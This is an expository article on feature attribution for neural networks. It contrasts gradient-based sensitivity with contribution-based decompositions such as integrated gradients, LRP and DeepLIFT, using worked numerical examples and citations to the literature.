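# Gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution: sensitivity and contribution as explanation targets

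## Two questions an attribution score can answer

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of machine learning models. Given a trained model and one input, they assign each part of the input a numerical score for its importance to the prediction. Researchers built many of these methods for neural networks, which have too many parameters for anyone to work out the reasons for a prediction by inspecting them.

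The usual example is an image classifier, a function that takes a photograph as a list of pixel values and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class it has learned to recognise, such as rooster, volcano or coffee cup. A last step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods usually start from the logit of one chosen class, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, follows this convention. Probabilities are less convenient because the probability of "rooster" can rise when only the logit for another bird has fallen.

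Attribution methods give each feature of an input a number, called its attribution score. The features are pixels or patches in an image, words or pieces of words in a text, and columns in a table. For an image, the scores form a heatmap, in which colour shows how high each pixel scored. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) shows a heatmap for a photograph that a network correctly labels "rooster", and the bright areas are the bird's red comb and wattle.

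Many methods use the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each feature. For a pixel, this is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel alone gets brighter. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce the whole list, however many features there are. Many methods also need a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution relative to a baseline. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. For object recognition, their baseline is a black image.

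### Sensitivity and contribution

A feature's "importance" can mean at least two things. Sensitivity is how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly at the actual input, which is the feature's entry in the gradient. Contribution is how much of the output the feature accounts for, compared with a stated alternative such as its absence.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with a model small enough to check by hand. It predicts an investor's total capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

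C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so a spare dollar should go into the second investment, regardless of how much money is already in either. Now suppose x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, which makes C $115,000. Against a baseline of zero, the first investment contributes $105,000 of this and the second $10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the last figure, which must be a misprint, because the total only works out with 10,000.) The ranking is reversed, since the second investment has almost ten times the slope of the first but less than a tenth of its contribution.

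Ancona and colleagues add that the two kinds of attribution converge only when the model is linear. This convergence is limited, since the two kinds of score still give different orders in the linear example. The slopes of a linear model are the same everywhere, so multiplying each slope by the amount invested gives the contribution exactly, and anyone who knows the amounts can convert one kind of score to the other.

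That shortcut fails for a curved function, where the slope and the contribution can even have opposite signs. Suppose a crop's yield is f(x) = x(3 − x), where x is the amount of fertiliser. At x = 2 the yield is 2, against 0 with no fertiliser, so the fertiliser's contribution is +2. But the slope there is 3 − 2x = −1, so a little more fertiliser would lower the yield. At x = 3 the yield is back to 0, so the contribution is zero, while the slope is −3. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) warns users of a broad class of contribution methods not to infer from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a zero score that the output is insensitive to the feature.

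Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, put the difference in terms of a network that detects cars. Scoring pixels by the gradient, which they call sensitivity analysis, addresses the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" The more basic question is "what makes this image a car?" Their reason has to do with what the scores add up to. A common version of sensitivity analysis squares each partial derivative:

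Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Adding the squared scores over all features gives ‖∇f‖², the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at this input. The squared scores therefore divide the model's local steepness among the features, not its output f(x). For the investment model, the sum is 1.05² + 10², or about 101.1, whether the investor's capital is $115,000 or nothing.

The rooster photograph is a more visual example. Yellow flowers hide part of the bird, and Samek and colleagues point out that a sensitivity heatmap would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and raise the score. The flowers themselves are not evidence that the picture contains a rooster. A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes, and painting in the hidden part of a bird is not a tiny change, so the example is probably best read as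 an illustration of the question and not as a prediction about every gradient map.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested the difference on artificial data, where they knew how each feature affected the outcome. They generated data from the formula Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus random noise, trained a neural network on 2,000 cases and explained its predictions for 1,000 test cases. The plain gradient consistently gave X₁, X₂ and X₄ scores close to one. These scores are correct as slopes, since raising any of the three features by one unit raises Y by one unit, but they misstate the features' contributions. For example, X₄ is a yes-or-no feature that adds nothing to Y when it is zero, yet its score is still about one. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gave the distribution of effects they expected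 for a baseline of zero.

Koenen and Wright use this to explain the disagreement problem, in which different attribution methods often rank the features of the same prediction differently. They argue that the methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, not because some give better explanations. If that is right, much of the disagreement is like that between the two rankings of the investments, and improving the methods would not remove it.

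In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, written for readers in geoscience, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) also distinguish sensitivity, which has units of output per unit of input, from contribution, which has units of output. This difference is hard to see in the investment model because its inputs and output are all in dollars. In a model that predicts rainfall in millimetres from temperature and wind speed, one slope is in millimetres per degree and the other in millimetres per metre per second, so ranking them against each other is fairly arbitrary. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides the temperature slope by 1.8 and leaves the wind slope unchanged. The contributions are both in millimetres, so one can compare them and add them up. In images every pixel has the same unit, which may be why the problem is easy to overlook there.

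Mamalakis and colleagues also work through a small nonlinear case, Y = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point where both features are zero and Y is 1. The slopes there are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, so the output is sensitive only to X₁. But sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so the entire output comes from the X₂ term. Attributing that output to X₂ assumes that the absence of X₂ means dropping the cosine from the sum. If absence means setting X₂ to zero, then X₂ is already absent and contributes nothing. Measuring a contribution, unlike a slope, always requires choosing what absence means.

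Mamalakis and colleagues regard the two kinds of score as equally valuable, but Koenen and Wright call the gradient unsuitable for measuring a feature's effect on an individual prediction. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025), which covers models that predict the time until an event such as death, says that gradient scores are not attributions in the classical sense. Ancona and colleagues say the choice depends on the task. Gradients show how to change an input to get a desired change in the output, as when an attacker looks for the smallest alteration that makes a classifier fail. For explanation, they think people usually want to know the effect of a feature's presence.

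### One word, several meanings

Inconsistent terminology makes the two questions harder to keep apart. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) list five meanings that earlier work has given to a pixel's "contribution", including sensitivity. This usage still appears in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which describes gradients as a way to quantify each feature's contribution to the output.

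"Sensitivity" is the more confusing word, because some of its best-known uses concern contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom Sensitivity(a) requires that if an input and its baseline differ in exactly one feature, and the model's outputs for them differ too, that feature receives a nonzero score. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output has changed by 1, and only x can be responsible. But the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient, the standard measure of sensitivity, violates Sensitivity(a). Even specialists get this wrong. Sarpong and Commey correctly report that raw gradients fail the axiom, but elsewhere in the same survey they give raw gradients as an example of a method that satisfies it.

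Ancona and colleagues use the word in yet another way for Sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every set of n features, the scores add up to the change in output from removing the whole set. In the investment model, removing the second investment lowers the output by $10,000, which is its contribution score, and removing both lowers it by $115,000, which is the sum of the two scores. When n is the total number of features, the condition becomes completeness, meaning that the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Ancona and colleagues also turn the property into a metric. For a given input and set size, they draw a hundred random sets of features and measure how well the summed scores correlate with the actual changes in output. Both the property and the metric concern contribution, so the slopes of 1.05 and 10 would fail the test for the investment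 model.

The term "occlusion sensitivity" goes back at least to Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They moved a grey square over an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position to test whether the model was locating the object or just relying on its surroundings. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Das and colleagues compute the same kind of map by subtracting the class score after masking a region from the original score, using squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide. Masking a square of that size is not a small change, and the difference in scores is not divided by the size of the change, so the map shows the effect of removal, not a slope. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) instead uses "sensitivity" for a property of the explanation, which is low when inputs that lie close together receive similar attributions.

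The terms "local" and "global" are similarly confusing. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global". In most other work, as Mamalakis and colleagues note, a local method explains one specific prediction and a global method finds the features that matter across all samples. In that sense, the $105,000 and the $10,000 are both local scores because they apply to one investor. Ancona and colleagues therefore classify integrated gradients (which averages slopes on the way from the baseline to the input) as global, while Sarpong and Commey classify it as local.

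### Targets and computations

Whether a method uses gradients or perturbations, which alter the input and run the model again, does not always match whether it measures sensitivity or contribution. In the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, Molnar sorts the methods first by whether they use gradients or perturbations and then by whether they compare the input with a reference image. Integrated gradients uses both gradients and a reference image.

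Ancona and colleagues show that a feature's contribution, the drop in output when the feature is set to zero, equals its value times the average slope between zero and that value. In the fertiliser example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 1, so the contribution is 2 × 1 = 2. A method can therefore compute a contribution from derivatives. The least computationally demanding way to try this is gradient × input, which uses the slope at the actual input instead of the average. Montavon and colleagues explain that it treats a feature as relevant if the feature is present in the data and the model reacts to it. Gradient × input is exact when the output is a straight-line function of the feature. For the fertiliser, it gives 2 × (−1) = −2, which has the right size but the wrong sign.

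Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT pass the prediction back through the network layer by layer. Ancona and colleagues prove that common versions of both are equivalent to multiplying a modified gradient by the input or by its difference from the baseline, so these methods also measure contribution.

One can also estimate a slope without derivatives by changing a feature slightly, rerunning the model and dividing the change in output by the change in the feature. This takes an extra run for every feature, so there is little reason to do it when the gradient is available. SmoothGrad perturbs the input many times with random noise, but it averages the gradients at the noisy copies, so its target is still sensitivity.

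Learned masks mark which parts of an input to keep or delete in order to preserve or destroy a prediction. They combine the two computations, since they perturb the input and are usually optimized with gradients. Grad-CAM is also hard to classify. Molnar groups it with the gradient-only methods, but its formula multiplies averaged gradients by the activations of an internal layer, which makes it similar to gradient × input. The table sorts the methods by target and main computation. It lists Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding features, under perturbation because the general-purpose estimators run the model on altered inputs.

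| Target | Gradients | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: slope at the actual input | Plain gradient, squared gradient, SmoothGrad | Small nudges to one feature at a time |
| Contribution: share of the output, against a stated alternative | Gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM (at an internal layer) | Occlusion, Shapley values, learned masks (with a gradient-based search) |

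## The case for sensitivity: using the gradient itself

The plain gradient requires the fewest choices of any method in the table. It needs no baseline, patch size or number of steps, and one backward pass scores every feature. The model also runs only on the real input, so the scores don't depend on how it behaves on altered inputs, such as a photograph with a grey square in the middle.

Using the raw gradient avoids the need for a baseline, whose meaning can depend on how the inputs are encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits and give identical outputs, although one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their raw gradients are also identical, but gradient × input and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline give different heatmaps for the two networks, because zero means black in one encoding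 and white in the other.

Sarpong and Commey also note that two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, and that a feature the output does not depend on gets a score of exactly zero. The second property helps gradients in tests of whether a method can tell used features from unused ones.

The main argument for the gradient is that some people need to know exactly which small change would move the output. Take an attacker who wants to make a classifier fail and may change each pixel by at most ε. For small changes, the output moves by the sum of each pixel's slope times its change. The attacker therefore does best to shift every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope, which moves the output by

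ε · (|∂f/∂x₁| + |∂f/∂x₂| + …)

Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeats this kind of step many times. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, ran it on small images for 40 steps, each a tenth of the allowed change. They used the gradient of the loss, the error that training minimises, rather than the gradient of a logit. The attacker needs to know what the next change will do, so contribution scores would not help here.

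Gradients are also useful for recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the gradient shows whether a little more income would raise the applicant's score. A large positive contribution from income does not show this, and Bilodeau and colleagues warn against assuming that it does.

Gradients are also useful for debugging. The Alan Turing Institute's *Gradient Saliency* suggests using them to check whether a skin lesion classifier relies on irregular borders or on rulers and hair in the photograph. *STAR* (2026) applies them to a robot policy, a model that turns camera images into movements, to see whether the chosen action depends on the object the robot should handle. In normal operation, the gradients were often weak on that object or spread over the robot and the background. Gradients can also be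 computed for quantities other than predictions. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) takes a score for how much one training image influenced a prediction and differentiates it with respect to that image's pixels.

### From saliency maps to SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made the gradient into a heatmap that they called a class saliency map. They start from a linear model, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image as a list of pixel values, and take the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it well. This is the first-order Taylor expansion, and its weights are the slopes at that image:

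S(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" makes a saliency map by running the network on an image, choosing a class and propagating the derivative of that class's logit back to the pixels. Each colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and the map uses the largest absolute value. The published maps average the results over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

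The maps contained information about where objects were, even though the network had been trained only on class labels. Simonyan and colleagues treated the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, used a colour-based algorithm to fill in the rest, and drew a box around the largest connected region. This method had an error rate of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked object locations.

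The linear example already shows the weakness of ranking features by the size of their weights. This ranking put the second investment ahead of the first, although the second accounted for less than a tenth as much capital. Simonyan and colleagues also interpret the pixels with the largest gradients as those that need to change least to affect the score most, and they expect these pixels to lie on the object. The first claim is true by definition, but the second is a guess about trained networks. Textbooks still conflate the two. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at".

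Saliency maps are usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two explanations. The scattered pixels might really matter to the network, or the slopes might fluctuate so sharply that their values at any one point mean little. To illustrate the latter, they moved gradually from a photograph to a noisy copy that looks the same to a person. The network classified every image on the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel changed a great deal. Their remedy was to average the maps M of many noisy copies of the image:

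M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

The noise is Gaussian, and Smilkov et al. recommend a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values. They saw little further change beyond about 50 noisy copies, so SmoothGrad takes roughly 50 backward passes where the plain gradient takes one. In a random sample of 200 images, they found its maps consistently more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients. They judged coherence by eye because they had no ground truth, and a more coherent map isn't necessarily more accurate.

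Sarpong and Commey point out that if the slopes keep their signs, SmoothGrad's average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's average output over the noisy copies. SmoothGrad then still measures sensitivity, but of a slightly different function. Taking absolute values before averaging produces a map that is not the gradient of any smoothed model. SmoothGrad also loses the advantage of computing the gradient at the real input. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range of values, which makes the map noisier. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) avoids the sampling by filtering high frequencies out of the gradient map.

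### Flat and jagged functions

A feature can matter a great deal even when its gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat above x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but the output is 1, and x accounts for all of it against a baseline of 0. The function is saturated there, meaning that the output has stopped responding to the feature that raised it.

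The zero is correct as a sensitivity, because no small change to x changes the output. But it is little help to someone who wants to lower the output, because it doesn't show that they would have to reduce x by more than 1. SmoothGrad barely helps. If inputs range from 0 to 2, the recommended noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4, so fewer than one noisy copy in a hundred falls below 1, where the slope is 1, and the averaged slope is at most about 0.006.

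Gradients give odd results on real networks too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) examines the gradients of Inception, an image classifier, for a photograph of a camera. Most of the pixels with high gradients lie outside the camera. The gradients often missed the relevant pixels in other images as well.

Deep networks can also have the opposite problem, where the slope changes almost at random from one input to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with random weights, 200 neurons in each layer, and a single number as input and output. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

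They explain this by counting paths through the network. A ReLU neuron passes a signal on when it is active and blocks it otherwise, and the gradient is a sum over all paths made up of active neurons. For a typical input, half of the neurons in a layer are active, and half of those are also active for a second typical input. Each layer therefore halves the share of paths that the two inputs have in common, and after L layers the correlation between their gradients is 1/2ᴸ. For 24 layers this is about one in 17 million.

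Most modern image networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With these and a suitable rescaling, the correlation falls only about as fast as 1/√L. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 if the network scales what each layer adds down to a tenth of its size, and 0.1 if it does not. All these figures are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The result therefore makes Smilkov and colleagues' explanation of the speckle plausible, but it does not prove that explanation for any trained classifier.

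### Which output to differentiate

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, object to taking the gradient of a logit in the first place. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the softmax numerator and denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so every probability stays the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

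Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits f₁ = 2x₁ and f₂ = 0. The slopes of f₁ are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Adding 100x₂ to both logits changes these slopes to 2 and 100, so x₂ dominates the map even though it has no effect on either probability. Ordinary training doesn't directly prevent this, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities.

The argument applies to any score computed from a single logit, including the usual forms of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. It also applies to contribution scores. If x₂ is 1, setting it to zero in the altered model lowers the first logit by 100 but does not change the probabilities. The argument does not apply to probabilities, their logarithms, the loss or the difference between two logits, or to the gradients of any of these. Nor does it apply to models that predict a quantity directly or make a yes-or-no decision from one logit, because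 they have no second logit that could shift by the same amount and cancel the change.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps based on logits were strongly distorted and tended to highlight the same corner regardless of the class, while those based on probabilities did not change.

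Switching to probabilities also has drawbacks. A class's probability depends on the other classes' logits too, which is why Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits when generating images typical of a class. Probabilities also saturate. With two classes, the slope of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the logits, so at p = 0.999 it is about a thousand times smaller. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) still favours probabilities, and in preliminary tests their logarithms mostly gave similar maps. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) differentiates the true class's logit minus an aggregate of the competing ones. If the aggregate is an average, the shift g cancels. Such a difference is probably the best choice for most purposes, since it avoids both the arbitrary shift and the factor p(1 − p).

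If training leaves the logit gradients so free, it is puzzling that they look sensible at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits double as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this hidden model. They trained variants of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to strengthen or weaken the match between the hidden model and real images. Then they deleted the pixels with the lowest scores and measured how much accuracy remained. Gradients from the variants with a better match identified unimportant pixels best, and those from the variant with a worse match did worst. The better-matched variants' gradients even identified unimportant pixels for the standard network better than its own gradients did. A good result on this test may therefore reflect the images more than the network under study. Srinivas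 and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where they can.

### Do the steepest pixels matter most?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the claim that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction. They trained a model and ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients. Then they made two altered datasets, one keeping only the top k percent of pixels in each image and the other only the bottom k percent, with all other pixels set to zero. They trained a new model of the same architecture on each. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the accuracy of the model trained on top pixels minus that of the model trained on bottom pixels. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with the largest gradients carry less information about the label than those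 with the smallest.

They varied k from 5% to 100% and averaged five runs. For small fully connected networks, the ranking passed on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, it did no better than a random ranking for most values of k. The larger convolutional networks did worst, with consistently negative DiffROAR for k below 40% on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet.

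Adversarial training uses images that an attack like the one above has altered, so that the model learns to resist small changes. The fully connected networks trained this way had positive scores at every k below 100%, and at k = 10% on SVHN they outscored the standard ones by roughly 10–30%. The convolutional networks also passed reasonably well. Allowing larger attacks during training raised the scores on all four datasets.

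Shah and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of retraining, which is that nobody knows which pixels the original model used. So they built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other shows a square pattern that is the same in both classes. The models reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of standard models highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained models highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the standard models' gradients also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of the square pattern feature leakage, because the gradients for one image also mark places where the evidence appears in other images.

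Shah and colleagues then reduced the problem to ten features. Each example has +1 or −1 in one of the first five features and zeros elsewhere, and the label is the sign of the nonzero value. A standard network with one hidden layer classified every test example correctly, but its gradient was equally large for all the first five features and zero for the rest. They prove that, in the limit of infinite width, a network that separates the classes by the widest margin can have exactly this gradient pattern. When the same architecture was trained to resist changes of up to 0.35 in each feature, its gradient was large only for the nonzero feature.

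### What these results refute

A defender of gradients can use the ten-feature case to reply. Suppose the second feature is +1 and the other nine are zero. Raising the fourth feature slightly would also raise the score for the positive class, because in other examples a positive value there is the evidence for that class. Equal slopes therefore correctly show which small changes would matter. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value leaves a nonzero attribution only for the second feature, which is the one the prediction rests on. Shah and colleagues refute only the use of slopes as contributions.

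In *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?* (2024), Yasin, Hare and Marcu grant that gradients measure sensitivity by definition, but report experiments in which gradients do not necessarily find the features that are important to a prediction. A single score may be unable to measure both sensitivity and importance. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can satisfy both completeness and a condition they use to express local importance.

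The contrast with adversarially trained models also fits the reply. Standard networks are easy to fool with tiny changes spread over many pixels, so a map that is bright in many places describes them accurately. An attacker limited to ε per pixel can move the output by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, and adversarial training in effect penalises that sum. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) make this precise for networks with one hidden layer. They study an objective loosely equivalent to adversarial training and let the data and the network grow while ε shrinks. The solutions approach one of the most accurate classifiers possible, specifically one that minimises the average sum of absolute slopes plus a measure of complexity. Penalising absolute values tends to push many of those values to zero,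 which would explain why the maps of these models have few bright pixels.

Adversarial training produces cleaner gradient maps, but they come from a different model, often a less accurate one. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it raised the maps' Gini index from 0.49 to 0.68 and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9% to 80.5%. The index is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the map's total. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%. On all three datasets, the maps also became less stable relative to the model's output, so an explanation could change noticeably while the logits hardly changed. Blurring the network's intermediate feature maps during training recovered part of that stability.

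The reply is weaker against jagged functions, where the slope can be a poor guide even to small changes. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, fast wave, ε·sin(mx), to a model's loss, where ε is now the wave's height. If ε is 0.001 and m is 10,000, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. The new slope is correct, but it reverses within about 0.0003 units of x, and few people who want to fix a model or appeal a decision can use a change that small. An average slope over a realistic range of changes is more useful to them than the slope at a single point, which is a better argument for SmoothGrad than how its maps look.

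## The case for decomposition: sharing out the prediction among the features

An averaged slope is still a rate of change, but many people who ask for an explanation want to know where an amount came from. A driver whose insurer's model sets a $900 premium may ask how much of it is due to age, to past claims and to the car. On the decomposition view, an explanation should give each feature a share of the output, and the shares should add up to the output or to its difference from the output at a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues cite insurance premiums as a case where this property, called completeness, is clearly desirable, because people use the number itself and not just the top-ranked class.

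One can also add up the shares of a group of features. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, a network predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the score and unbonded pairs for −3%. In a related network, several atoms of the same molecule received identical shares although they were bonded to different atoms. This helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs.

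### From slopes to shares

The simplest decomposition method is gradient × input, which gives each feature the score

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

As in the investment model, multiplying a slope by the number of units by which the feature differs from zero turns it into an amount of output. If the slopes stayed the same all the way back to zero, setting every feature to zero would lower the output by exactly the sum of these products:

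f(x) − f(0) ≈ x₁ · ∂f/∂x₁ + x₂ · ∂f/∂x₂ + …

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that gradient × input has an implicit baseline of zero.

The approximation can be poor when the slopes change. Ancona and colleagues use a small function that shows this well:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

At (3, 2) the output is 2 · 2 = 4, and at (0, 0) it is 0, so there is a difference of 4 to share out. Both slopes at (3, 2) are 2, because the slope for each feature is the value of the other factor. Gradient × input gives x₁ a score of 3 · 2 = 6 and x₂ a score of 2 · 2 = 4, which add up to 10. The total is too high for two reasons. The method credits the first unit of x₁ at the full slope, although that unit had no effect. It also applies the slopes at (3, 2) to the whole change from (0, 0), although the slope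 for each feature was lower when the other feature was smaller.

The scores can also jump. For f(x) = ReLU(x − 10), the share of x is 0 when x is below 10. Just above 10 the slope is 1, so the share is a little over 10, although the output is still close to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the shares add up to the output only if the bias, the constant −10, also gets a share of −10.

### Averaging the slope along a path

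Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope on a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Because the average covers the whole line between them, a feature can get a share even if the output is saturated at the input.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the output at the point x′ + α(x − x′). As α grows, each feature changes at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

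g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the integrated gradients. The argument only requires the function to be continuous and to have a slope almost everywhere, which is true of ReLU networks.

In the example, the line from (0, 0) to (3, 2) consists of the points (3α, 2α). Both slopes are zero until α reaches 1/3, where x₁ passes 1. After that, the slope for x₁ is 2α and the slope for x₂ is 3α − 1. The shares are

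- x₁: 3 · ∫ 2α dα from 1/3 to 1 = 3 · (1 − 1/9) = 8/3
- x₂: 2 · ∫ (3α − 1) dα from 1/3 to 1 = 2 · 2/3 = 4/3

These add up to 4, as they should. The first feature's share is twice the second's, compared with 1.5 times under gradient × input.

In practice, users compute the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line and average the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness means the shares should add up to the actual difference in output, so users can compare the two and add more points if they disagree.

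### Passing the output back through the layers

LRP and DeepLIFT avoid the repeated gradient computations by dividing the output one layer at a time. LRP, which dates from 2015, starts with the output itself, which it calls relevance, and passes it back until it reaches the input. Suppose neuron j computes the weighted sum zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ before applying its nonlinearity. The ε rule shares out the neuron's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to what each input added to that sum:

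Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If a neuron without a bias receives 6 from one input and −2 from another, zⱼ is 4. If the neuron's relevance is 8, the inputs get relevances of 12 and −4, which again add up to 8.

LRP's conservation principle requires the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer. The ε rule meets this requirement only approximately, because the bias and ε absorb part of the relevance. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) lists the ε rule among the few LRP rules that fail even a relaxed version of the condition. Other rules, such as the αβ rule, treat positive and negative contributions differently. The αβ rule scales positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) gives α − β = 1 as the condition for conservation.

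DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and a baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the reference, and records how much every neuron differs between the two runs. It then divides the difference in output, Δt, into contributions that add up to Δt. To do this it uses multipliers, which are slopes over a finite step:

multiplier = contribution of Δx to Δt / Δx

For a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For a nonlinearity with one input, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx, the change in output divided by the change in input. Multiplying these along each route from a feature to the network's output, then adding the products, gives that feature's multiplier, so a single backward pass can compute the multipliers for all features.

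In the ReLU(x − 10) example with a reference of 0, an input of 11 raises the output from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 1/11, so the share of x is 11 · 1/11 = 1. An input just above 10 gets a share just above zero, so the jump disappears. The bias never gets a share.

### Where the methods coincide

The modified gradients that Ancona and colleagues derive for LRP and DeepLIFT show how similar the four methods are. Backpropagation multiplies the weights along each path by the slopes of the nonlinearities, and LRP and DeepLIFT replace those slopes with different ones. In the table, σ is the nonlinearity, z is its input and z′ is the value of z at the baseline.

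| Method | Multiplies by | Slope at each nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | x | σ′(z) |
| LRP with the ε rule | x | σ(z)/z |
| DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | x − x′ | (σ(z) − σ(z′))/(z − z′) |
| Integrated gradients | x − x′ | σ′(z), with the whole gradient averaged over the path |

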